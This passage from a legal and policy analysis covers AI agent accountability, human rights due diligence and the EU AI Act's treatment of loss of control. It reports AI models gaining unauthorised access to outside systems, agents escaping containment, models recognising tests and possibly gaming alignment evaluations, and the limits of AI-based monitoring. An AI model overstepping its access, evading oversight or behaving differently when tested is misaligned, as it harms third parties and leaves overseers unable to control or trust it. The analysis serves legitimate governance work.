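In each version of the hospital case, the state's duty is easier to establish than any individual's blame. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this difference since 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap". As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* summarises his argument, manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee what a learning machine will do. On this argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

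The same paper applies this argument to AI agents. Users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent, so it is hard to blame any one of them. The agent cannot be responsible either, because it has no legal personality and may have no intent. An agent might therefore do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being guilty.

One reply is that this asks for too much foresight. Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer and deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner does not intend what the tiger does but knows what it could do, and is responsible for the missing lock. Nelson told Tucker that he might not go as far as calling the models tigers without locks, but he thought the comparison was a decent way to approach the question. If the comparison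 holds, a company can be at fault for releasing something unpredictable without adequate precautions, even if it could not predict the result. The reply does not cover a company that took every reasonable precaution.

Another reply is that the law already deals with harmful objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that existing law treats AI like any other object that can cause harm, and that tort law, which compensates people for injuries, works most smoothly when a court can trace each harm to one or more people. Autonomous systems make this approach harder to apply, but not useless. A legislature can also make operators pay regardless of fault, as many countries do for dangerous animals or nuclear accidents. An injured patient would then have someone to claim from, though a philosopher might still see a gap in responsibility, because this would not establish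 that anyone was morally to blame.

The argument for a responsibility gap is therefore convincing for criminal guilt in some cases, but much weaker for compensation and regulation. The gap's legal importance also depends on which option a party has chosen. Under the first option, Article 9 requires measures "to ensure accountability and responsibility" for adverse impacts from companies' AI activities. If nobody in Norway had to answer for the hospital leak, that would be evidence that Norway had not done enough, rather than an excuse for Norway. Under the second option, Article 9 does not apply to private companies, so a party could try to address the risk without settling who is responsible.

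Courts have had little chance to test any of this. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. But he said his company would not take legal action for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

### Could an AI agent have duties of its own?

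Some researchers would fill the remaining gap by giving duties to AI agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written after reports of agents escaping their containment, proposes extending responsibility to agents where tracing it to people is impractical. This can happen when different people own parts of an agent and none of them directly determines its behaviour. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* focuses on agents with no identifiable owner, such as the copy in the hospital case, and treats legal personality as a set of obligations that a society can assign for practical reasons. On this view, a society can assign them without deciding whether the agent is conscious or deserves blame.

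This approach has precedents. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, and in many countries a court can seize a ship to satisfy a claim even if its owner does not appear in court. A court could similarly freeze an AI agent's account or order hosting companies to stop running the agent.

An agent can pay for harm only if it has money. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain system in which agents could trade, sets out three models of liability:

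- Under sponsor liability, the person or company that created or operates the agent pays for all the harm it does.
- Under compulsory insurance, an insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever is liable. Premiums depend partly on the agent's safety certificates and past performance.
- Under self-liability, the agent deposits cryptocurrency in advance as security for any damage.

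Sponsor liability would work in the original hospital case, but not for a copy whose operator has gone bankrupt. Insurance could cover the copy if the policy included escapes. A deposit would need to be large to compensate 40,000 patients, and an escaped copy would have no reason to add to it.

Other objections are stronger. A company could give risky work to an agent with few assets and then direct every claim to the agent. It might be unclear whether two copies of an agent were one legal person or two. Penalties may not deter an agent as they would a person or a company, and *Agents of Chaos* found that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable even to their owners.

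The Convention neither requires nor forbids giving AI agents legal duties. If a party recognised some agents as legal persons, those agents might count as private actors, and their acts would then fall under Article 3(1)(b) even on the narrow reading. But the party would still have to address the risks arising from the companies that built and ran them. Making an agent liable would not fulfil that duty if the agent could neither pay nor be stopped.

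## Can companies carry out human rights due diligence on highly autonomous systems?

Companies can already carry out much of human rights due diligence on highly autonomous systems, but they cannot yet assess the risks reliably. They can restrict what an AI agent has access to, record what it does, investigate incidents and publish the results, but they cannot dependably predict how it will behave in untested situations or show that a disastrous failure is as unlikely as they believe. For now, a careful company has to rely more on limiting what an agent can do than on predicting its behaviour.

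### What do Guiding Principles 11 to 24 expect?

The United Nations text of the Guiding Principles sets out the corporate responsibility to respect human rights in fourteen principles:

- Principles 11 and 12: The responsibility to avoid and address harm covers all internationally recognised human rights.
- Principle 13: Companies should deal with harm that they cause or contribute to, and with harm directly linked to their products, services or operations through a business relationship.
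- Principle 14: How much a company should do varies with its size and the severity of the possible harm.
- Principles 15 and 16: Companies need a public commitment approved by their most senior managers, a due diligence process and a way to remedy harm.
- Principles 17 to 21: Due diligence has four steps, which are to assess impacts, act on the findings, track the results and communicate them. It should start as early as possible in a new activity and continue as risks change.
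- Principle 22: Companies that have caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one.
- Principles 23 and 24: Companies should obey the law wherever they operate and treat the risk of involvement in gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. If they cannot address every impact at once, they should start with the most severe.

These principles contain no exemption for research, national security or defence. A developer should therefore carry out due diligence on a model that only its own engineers use, even if a government could argue that the Convention does not cover the model.

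The responsibility also covers more than the safety assessments that AI developers publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on catastrophic harm, such as from chemical and biological weapons or from misaligned models, which pursue goals or use methods their developers did not want. A model could pass that assessment and still reject disabled job applicants or reveal someone's medical history.

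### Did the company cause the harm?

What a company should do about harm depends on how it was involved. Suppose a developer trains a model, and a software firm uses it to build an agent that orders medicines for a pharmacy chain. The chain lets the agent work without anyone approving each order. To save money, the agent cancels a little-used epilepsy drug, and several hundred patients go without it.

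| Involvement | When it applies | In the example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own acts or omissions bring about the harm | The pharmacy chain ran the agent and failed to supply the drug | Stop the harm, prevent a repeat and provide a remedy |
| Contributing | The company adds to harm together with others, or makes it easier for them to cause it | The software firm included no safeguard against cancelling essential medicines | End its own contribution, press the others to act and help with the remedy |
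| Directly linked | The company did not contribute, but its product or service is connected to the harm through a business relationship | The developer tested the model properly and gave a clear warning, which the software firm ignored | Press the others to act and consider ending the relationship |

If the developer had known that its model often ignored spending rules and had sold it without a warning, it would instead have contributed to the harm. Whether a company contributed to a harm or was only directly linked to it therefore depends largely on what the company knew or should have known, and which precautions it took. This holds even if the harmful step is described as the agent's own, because building an agent without adequate safeguards is an act of the company.

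A real case is harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the open internet.

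Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the company had found the first three incidents, attributes what happened to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. By this account, the partner was not solely to blame and Anthropic at least contributed to the harm, so under Principle 22 the company should help to remedy it. Anthropic says it has notified all the affected parties, which is a first step.

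### Step one: assessing the impacts

Under Principle 18, a company should identify its actual and potential effects on human rights, using human rights expertise and consulting the people it may affect. It should do this before it starts a new activity or makes a major change, such as launching a product, and again at regular intervals.

The company then has to judge how severe each impact would be. The commentary on Principle 14 names three aspects of severity:

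- Scale is how serious the harm is for each person. A missed epilepsy drug rates high, because a seizure can kill.
- Scope is how many people the harm affects. In the pharmacy example it is several hundred.
- Irremediability is how far it is impossible to restore people to their previous situation. A pharmacy can correct a late delivery, but not a death.

Autonomy can increase all three. An agent can repeat one mistake in every branch before anyone notices, or take an irreversible step at night when nobody is there to stop it.

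Most of this assessment is feasible for the pharmacy agent. The chain knows who its patients are and which medicines they cannot do without. It can talk to patient groups and pharmacists, and run the agent in a simulated pharmacy before connecting it to real suppliers. The assessment is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model. Customers may use the model for thousands of tasks, so the developer cannot consult everyone affected or test every use. It could still examine the most sensitive uses and require customers to assess their own uses.

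The hardest part is predicting how the system will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

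Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review also assesses only one company, and only catastrophic harm rather than human rights in general. But that company has published an unusually detailed case for the safety of its models. If that case depends on what the models cannot yet do, it weakens as they become more capable.

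Measuring what models can do is not a secure basis for due diligence either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 2026, states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

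METR has reached similar conclusions about a second risk, that AI systems will automate research and development. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had been given much greater access to non-public data, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR was again less sure than the company, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

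Other companies share Anthropic's weakness. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

A company can therefore carry out the procedure in Principle 18 on a highly autonomous system, but it should treat a test that finds no dangerous behaviour as weak evidence of safety, not proof. It should still do the assessment, because finding a dangerous behaviour is useful.

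### Step two: acting on the findings

Under Principle 19, a company should give someone responsibility for each impact, along with the budget and authority to deal with it. For an AI agent, this person must be able to delay a release or switch the agent off, even if customers depend on it.

Many of the available measures do not require an accurate forecast of the agent's behaviour. The pharmacy chain could:

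- give the agent access to stock levels but not to patients' medical records
- limit how much it can spend or cancel in a day
- require a pharmacist's approval before it cancels the last supply of a prescription medicine
- start with one branch, and expand only after several months without serious problems
- keep a manual ordering process that staff can return to within hours

The third measure is especially useful because it separates steps the chain can reverse from those it cannot. The agent can still reorder plasters without asking anyone. However, every approval takes time and removes some of the autonomy the chain paid for. A pharmacist who receives 200 requests a day from the agent may also start approving them without reading them.

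A developer can change the model as well as its permissions. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. So leading developers can act on what they find, even at some commercial cost. But both companies decided for themselves how much to slow down and for how long.

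Under Principle 19, companies should also use their leverage, meaning their ability to change what others do. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has a lot of leverage, because it can set conditions for customers, watch for abuse and cut off anyone who ignores a warning. It loses most of that leverage if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then run a copy and remove its safeguards. A developer that publishes the weights has to do most of its due diligence before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

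### Step three: tracking the results

Under Principle 20, a company should check whether its measures work, using suitable indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company, including from the people affected. The pharmacy chain could count missed prescriptions and cancelled orders, and give patients a phone number for complaints.

AI agents are easier to track than employees in one respect, because a company can record every step they take. But the volume of records makes them difficult to review. Anthropic found the first three of its four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

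Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious or worse.

People could not have done this alone, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work. But when Claude is used to check Claude, the reviewer may share the faults of the model under review. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show how many unknown ones it missed.

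Companies also need to check that their safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. An assessment that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong for eleven months. Ordinary checks could have caught this failure much earlier, since it had little to do with the difficulty of understanding AI behaviour.

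### Step four: communicating

Under Principle 21, a company whose activities could cause severe harm should report formally on how it addresses that risk. The report should be accessible to its intended audience and give outsiders enough information to judge whether the company's response is adequate. It should not endanger anyone or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality.

Some developers already carry out human rights due diligence on highly autonomous systems. Anthropic published its risk report and let METR review parts of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outside reviewers can therefore examine unreleased systems, even when the developers are direct competitors.

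However, the value of that scrutiny depends on its terms. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. The November terms are closer to Principle 21 because they let METR tell readers when important evidence is missing. When a company holds a veto, the public may never see the reviews it dislikes, even if the reviewers are honest.

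Cotra worries that talk of auditing companies' claims about risk is premature, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly verify or disprove. A claim that risk is "low" is hard to check. It would be easier to check a claim that no agent can reach the internet from a certain test environment, or that a person reviews every request to delete customer data.

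Most of these reports are also written for specialists. A patient who did not receive an epilepsy drug would learn little from a long technical document about misalignment. To meet Principle 21, the pharmacy chain would have to tell its patients in plain language that an AI agent orders their medicines, what went wrong and whom to contact.

### How does Article 16(2) of the Convention compare?

Article 16(2) of the Convention lists seven features that a party's measures against AI risks must have. Under the first option, this requirement also covers the party's measures for private companies.

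| Article 16(2) | What the measures must do | Closest Guiding Principle | Feasible today for a highly autonomous system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Take account of context and intended use | 18 | Yes for an agent with one job, only partly for a general-purpose model |
| (b) | Take account of the severity and probability of potential impacts | 14 and 24 | Severity roughly, the probability of rare failures hardly at all |
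| (c) | Consider the views of stakeholders, where appropriate | 18 | Yes, if the company can identify who may be affected |
| (d) | Apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle | 17 | Yes, but frequent updates make it expensive |
| (e) | Include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts | 20 | Yes, although automated monitoring can miss incidents |
| (f) | Include documentation of risks, impacts and the approach to managing them | 21, in part | Yes |
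| (g) | Require testing before first use and after significant modification, where appropriate | 18 | Yes, but passing a test does not establish that the system is safe |

The Convention is more specific about technology than the Guiding Principles, which do not mention testing and expect companies to communicate rather than to keep particular records. Article 16 also covers harm to democracy and the rule of law, even though such harm may not violate any one person's rights. The Explanatory Report adds that parties should consider the broader context when they assess risks, including imbalances of power that could widen existing inequalities.

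The Guiding Principles also go further than Article 16(2) by expecting companies to report to the public and to address harm by their business partners. The documentation under Article 16(2)(f) could stay in a company's files. Article 16(2) covers AI systems and does not set out how the companies behind a system should influence one another.

Item (g) raises the question of when a modification to an agent becomes significant. A developer might make a small update to the model that has little effect on the pharmacy agent. If the chain then connects the agent to its payment system, the agent can do much more damage even though the model has not changed. National rules should therefore count new tools and permissions as modifications. Item (g) allows this because it refers to AI systems, not only to models.

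### What does HUDERIA add?

The Council of Europe has its own method, HUDERIA, which both public bodies and companies can use to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the general method, which the Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, and more detailed resources for the method's first stage, which the Committee approved a year later.

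The method has four elements:

1. A context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA, examines where the system will operate, how its developer built it and how people will use it. It ends with a triage, so that low-risk systems need no further work.
2. A stakeholder engagement process gathers the views of people whom the system may affect.
3. A risk and impact assessment estimates the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm.
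4. A mitigation plan sets out what to do, in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their previous situation, or compensate them.

The assessor should then repeat the review throughout the system's life, and more often when conditions change quickly.

The triage includes "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all. One is whether existing technologies and processes would solve the problem better. The pharmacy chain might find that reordering any medicine below a fixed level with a simple program would save nearly as much money as the agent, with much less risk. The four steps of the Guiding Principles can lead to the same conclusion, but HUDERIA puts the question at the start, before a company has spent heavily on the system.

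Several of HUDERIA's risk factors fit highly autonomous systems well. One is a high level of operational autonomy. HUDERIA warns that people who nominally supervise such a system may provide only an "illusory" sense of oversight. Another is the use of techniques that are inherently hard to explain, predict or verify, such as large language models. For a third, HUDERIA recommends built-in constraints that stop a system from autonomously exceeding its intended scope. For technology without a record of successful use in the same sector, the Council of Europe suggests compensating controls such as closer human oversight, independent expert review or a carefully supervised pilot.

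Under HUDERIA, assessors should also consider whether a system could contribute to wider harm when it operates alongside others with similar functions. This partly fills a gap in Article 16(2)(d), which refers to the lifecycle of a single system. If every pharmacy chain in a country used the same ordering agent, one fault could cause shortages nationwide, even though each chain might rate the risk as moderate in its own assessment.

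But HUDERIA is mostly a list of good questions. Under HUDERIA, the chain should estimate how likely its agent is to exceed its scope, but the guidance doesn't explain how to measure this. Its lists of risk factors do not specifically mention agents that copy themselves or evade monitoring. When the 2026 edition appeared, supporting resources on stakeholder engagement and on dividing responsibilities among companies were still to come. The resource on dividing responsibilities is especially important when a developer, a software firm and a customer each control part of an agent.

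HUDERIA has no legal force either. The Council of Europe states that it is not mandatory, is not an aid to interpreting the Convention and does not set minimum standards. A party could write it into national law, but even if a company completed every part of it, that would not prove that the state had met its duties under Article 16.

### Is there guidance for the companies that build these systems?

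UN guidance is more developed for companies that buy AI systems than for those that build them. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applies the Guiding Principles to states and companies that use AI but do not develop it. The Working Group, a body of independent experts, drew on more than 75 written submissions and found that many businesses were only beginning to understand how their use of AI affects human rights.

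The report confirms that a company's responsibility extends to AI systems that others developed, so a customer such as the pharmacy chain cannot defend itself by pointing out that it bought the agent from a reputable supplier.

The report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights is less useful for highly autonomous systems because it concentrates on "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks, and does not directly cover development. It notes that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life, and refers readers to the UN human rights office's B-Tech project for work on technology companies. But it gives little help in applying that principle to decisions such as whether a developer should let an unreleased model run its servers.

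The UN human rights office addressed the problem more directly in a report of 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office called for due diligence that is continuous, technically informed and able to capture "indirect and cumulative impacts from multiple AI agents". It also recommended a precautionary approach, in which states should not use AI systems, or should prohibit their use, in high-risk fields such as law enforcement and welfare if nobody can effectively mitigate the risks.

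That recommendation applies directly to systems whose behaviour companies cannot predict. It implies that being unable to assess a serious risk can be a reason not to use a system, even if no one has proved it dangerous. However, the report mainly clarifies what states must do, and it addresses companies chiefly by calling on states to regulate them with a mix of rules and incentives.

The OECD also publishes due diligence guidance for companies. Its 2018 guidance covers all sectors and has six steps, which are the four steps of the Guiding Principles with company policies added at the beginning and remedy at the end. When the Working Group reported in May 2025, the OECD was preparing separate guidance on human rights due diligence and AI. Such guidance can give companies a common procedure and vocabulary, but it cannot supply the missing methods for measuring how an agent will behave.

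### Which risk should a company deal with first?

Principle 24 applies when a company cannot address all its risks at once. The following example is purely illustrative, and the numbers do not describe any real system. A company's agents pose two risks:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening in a year | 50% | 0.1% |
| People harmed if it happens | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Can the company put the harm right? | Yes | No |
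| Expected number harmed per year | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The expected number of people harmed is the chance of the event multiplied by the number of people it would harm. For A this is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000, and for B it is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. A company that ranked risks by this number would start with A.

Principle 24 puts B first. It tells companies to begin with the most severe impacts, or those that a delay would make irremediable, and B would irreversibly harm a hundred times as many people. The United Nations (2012) guide to the corporate responsibility to respect human rights treats severity as the main factor in risk, but accepts that probability can sometimes help to decide which impacts to address first. The OECD's general guidance takes much the same view.

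Article 16(2)(b) of the Convention requires measures to take "due account" of both severity and probability, but gives them no relative weight. A party could tell companies to start with either the most severe risks or the most probable ones and still comply. HUDERIA also uses both factors and lets users decide how to combine them, for instance in a scoring table.

The simple calculation has a serious flaw, because it counts a correctable harm and an irreversible one as equally bad. Nobody would accept that if A means that 10,000 people wait a week for a refund and B means that a million people die. B comes first even when ranked by expected harm if an irreversible harm to one person counts as more than five times as bad as a correctable one.

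Ranking by severity alone has a different flaw, because it sets no minimum probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone on Earth would come before any other risk, although the expected number of deaths would be about eight. A company that followed this rule rigidly could spend years on remote dangers while its agents harmed thousands of people. Principle 24 does not require this, because it covers the order in which a company addresses risks, not how much it spends on each. Under Principle 11, the company should still address A, and if the fix takes an afternoon, the company need not wait until B is under control.

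A further reason to give severity more weight for highly autonomous systems is that the company probably does not know B's true probability. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is no more than 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 years of operation without such an event. Running 3,000 copies of an agent for one year would not be equivalent, because the copies share the same weaknesses and may all fail in the same situation. The ranking is sensitive to this figure. If the true chance were 0.5%, the expected numbers for A and B would be equal, and at 1% they would be 5,000 for A and 10,000 for B. Even on the simple calculation, the company could be sure that A came first only if it knew that B's true probability was less than five times its estimate, and nobody can measure the risk of a new kind of agent that precisely.

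## How have states put the duty into law?

Among the main signatories, the EU has the strongest law. Its AI Act already requires companies that supply the most capable models to assess how people might lose control of them. But the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a system does not count as high-risk just because it is autonomous. Norway, Ukraine, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the US federal government have no comparable law in force, although California does.

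A useful way to compare these laws is to check whether each one gives a company that runs a highly autonomous system a binding duty to assess the system's risks, to monitor what it does, and to stop it if it becomes dangerous.

### Which duties does the AI Act impose?

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the AI Act as the primary EU law for implementing the Convention. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers companies inside and outside the EU that supply AI systems or general-purpose models to the EU market, and companies that use AI systems there.

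Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. In the pharmacy example, the software firm that built the ordering agent is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed rules for high-risk systems. Some of these are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Others serve purposes on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, they will answer all three questions with a yes:

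- Providers must assess and manage risks throughout the system's life. Some deployers, including lenders that use credit scoring, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.
- Providers must build in automatic logs and follow the system's performance after sale. Deployers must monitor it in use and keep the logs for at least six months.
- Providers must design the system so that a person can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Deployers must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

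These duties would suit a highly autonomous system well, but whether they apply depends on the system's purpose. An agent that interviews and rejects job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the list. The pharmacy chain's agent probably is not, since the list does not include ordering stock. An agent that phones people about overdue loans could also fall outside the list, which covers assessing whether someone can repay a loan but not collecting the debt. The pharmacy agent or the debt-collection agent could work for months without anyone approving its actions, and the company running it would have very few duties under the Act.

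CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also found that agentic AI does not fit neatly into the Act's categories of high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and that much of the risk depends on how companies deploy it. Other EU laws can help. Data protection law, for example, may require the pharmacy chain to assess how its agent handles patients' records, but it does not cover the risk that a medicine runs out.

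### How do the rules for general-purpose models treat loss of control?

The Act sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Models are presumed to pose this risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties do not depend on how customers use the model, so they can apply to the developer of the model inside the pharmacy agent even though the agent is not high-risk.

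The EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice that explains how a company can meet these duties. Most of the leading Western developers signed its safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies in another way. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

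Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This can happen without anyone intending it, and the causes mentioned in the code include deception, self-replication and a model pursuing aims that people did not want.

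A signatory has to deal with this risk in several steps:

1. It writes scenarios of how people could lose control of the model.
2. It tests the model, using methods that reduce the chance of the model deceiving its testers.
3. It estimates the risk and compares it with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance.
4. It continues to develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
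5. It monitors the model after release.

Signatories must carry out the full process at least before the model goes on the market, and run lighter tests at other points in its life. They must also consider many features of highly autonomous systems, such as the ability to evade oversight or automate AI research, and a tendency to collude with other AI systems. These features include "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. The drafters could therefore ask companies to watch for unlawful behaviour without deciding whether a model can break the law.

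According to the law firm BCLP, companies must report within two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days if there has been a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report.

The code's main weakness is that each company sets its own criteria and judges whether its model meets them. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report show how uncertain such judgements can be. Under the code, signatories should respect the precautionary principle where science does not yet allow a complete assessment, but the code sets no limit on how much uncertainty is acceptable. It also covers only large-scale harm, so an agent that leaves several hundred patients without medicine might not pose a systemic risk.

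If the Commission disagrees with a company's judgement, it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But recalling a model may not stop every agent that uses it if the developer has published the weights.

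### What does the Act leave out?

The European Commission argued that the Act's exclusions for research, national security and military activities match those in the Convention, but they match only approximately.

The Act excludes AI systems that companies or public bodies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Like the Convention, it still covers civilian sales of a dual-use model. Unlike the Convention's national security exemption, the Act's exclusion does not mention compliance with human rights law, although other laws still require it.

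The Act also excludes systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion still applies after scientists start using a system, whereas the Convention's research exemption ends once a system is available for use. The EU would therefore need other laws to address risks from, for example, an AI system that runs experiments in a university laboratory every day.

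A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

It is unsettled whether the Act covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments and was written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The best argument for coverage is that the Act applies to providers that put systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Convention has no such phrase, so the Act is clearer on this point.

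There are two main arguments against coverage:

- For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, and its definition leaves out models that companies use for research or prototyping before release. Pistillo answers with recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. But the same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
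- Using a model to do AI research might count as scientific research. Pistillo replies that the exclusion covers only systems built and used solely for science, and compares the Act with EU chemicals law. That law treats small experiments under controlled conditions as scientific research, but treats work to scale up production as product development.

Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal deployment unless its sole purpose is scientific research. This is convincing for a company in Paris whose engineers use an unreleased model to build commercial products, but much less so for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff in San Francisco are not using a model "in the Union". Pistillo also considers the Act's rule on foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A court might apply this rule if an internal model in California wrote software for European customers, but the connection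 would be less direct than in an ordinary sale.

Under the code, a company that plans to release a model should manage systemic risks during development too. A company that never intends to release the model has a better argument that the Act does not apply, even if it considers the model too dangerous to sell.

The incidents of 2026 may soon test these limits. In October, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other companies' systems. Constantin (2026), who cites Euronews for this news in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such break-ins. One difficulty is that OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face.

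### What did the 2026 amendments change?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, mainly to simplify it and delay the rules for high-risk systems. Technical standards were late, and many national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
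| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

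The delay may create a gap in how the EU carries out the Convention. If the Convention took effect in April 2027, the earliest possible date, the EU would have promised to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies but would not yet be applying its own rules for high-risk systems. Until those rules applied, it would have to rely on data protection, discrimination and product safety law.

A company that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. For example, it could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Developers usually update agents often, so the exemption may help them less than it helps makers of simpler software, but it gives them a reason to avoid calling an update significant.

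A provider can break the new bans without intending harm. It does so if abusive images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. A deployer breaks the bans on use only if it tries to produce such images. The EU could write a rule like the one for providers to cover agents that break into computer networks, but it has not.

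The amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own group's general-purpose model. Codex would normally qualify, because OpenAI makes both the agent and the model. A single regulator can then examine both the model's behavior and the agent's permissions. National authorities still supervise most outside customers, so they would oversee a pharmacy chain that gave such an agent too much access.

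### Who must carry out due diligence under EU law?

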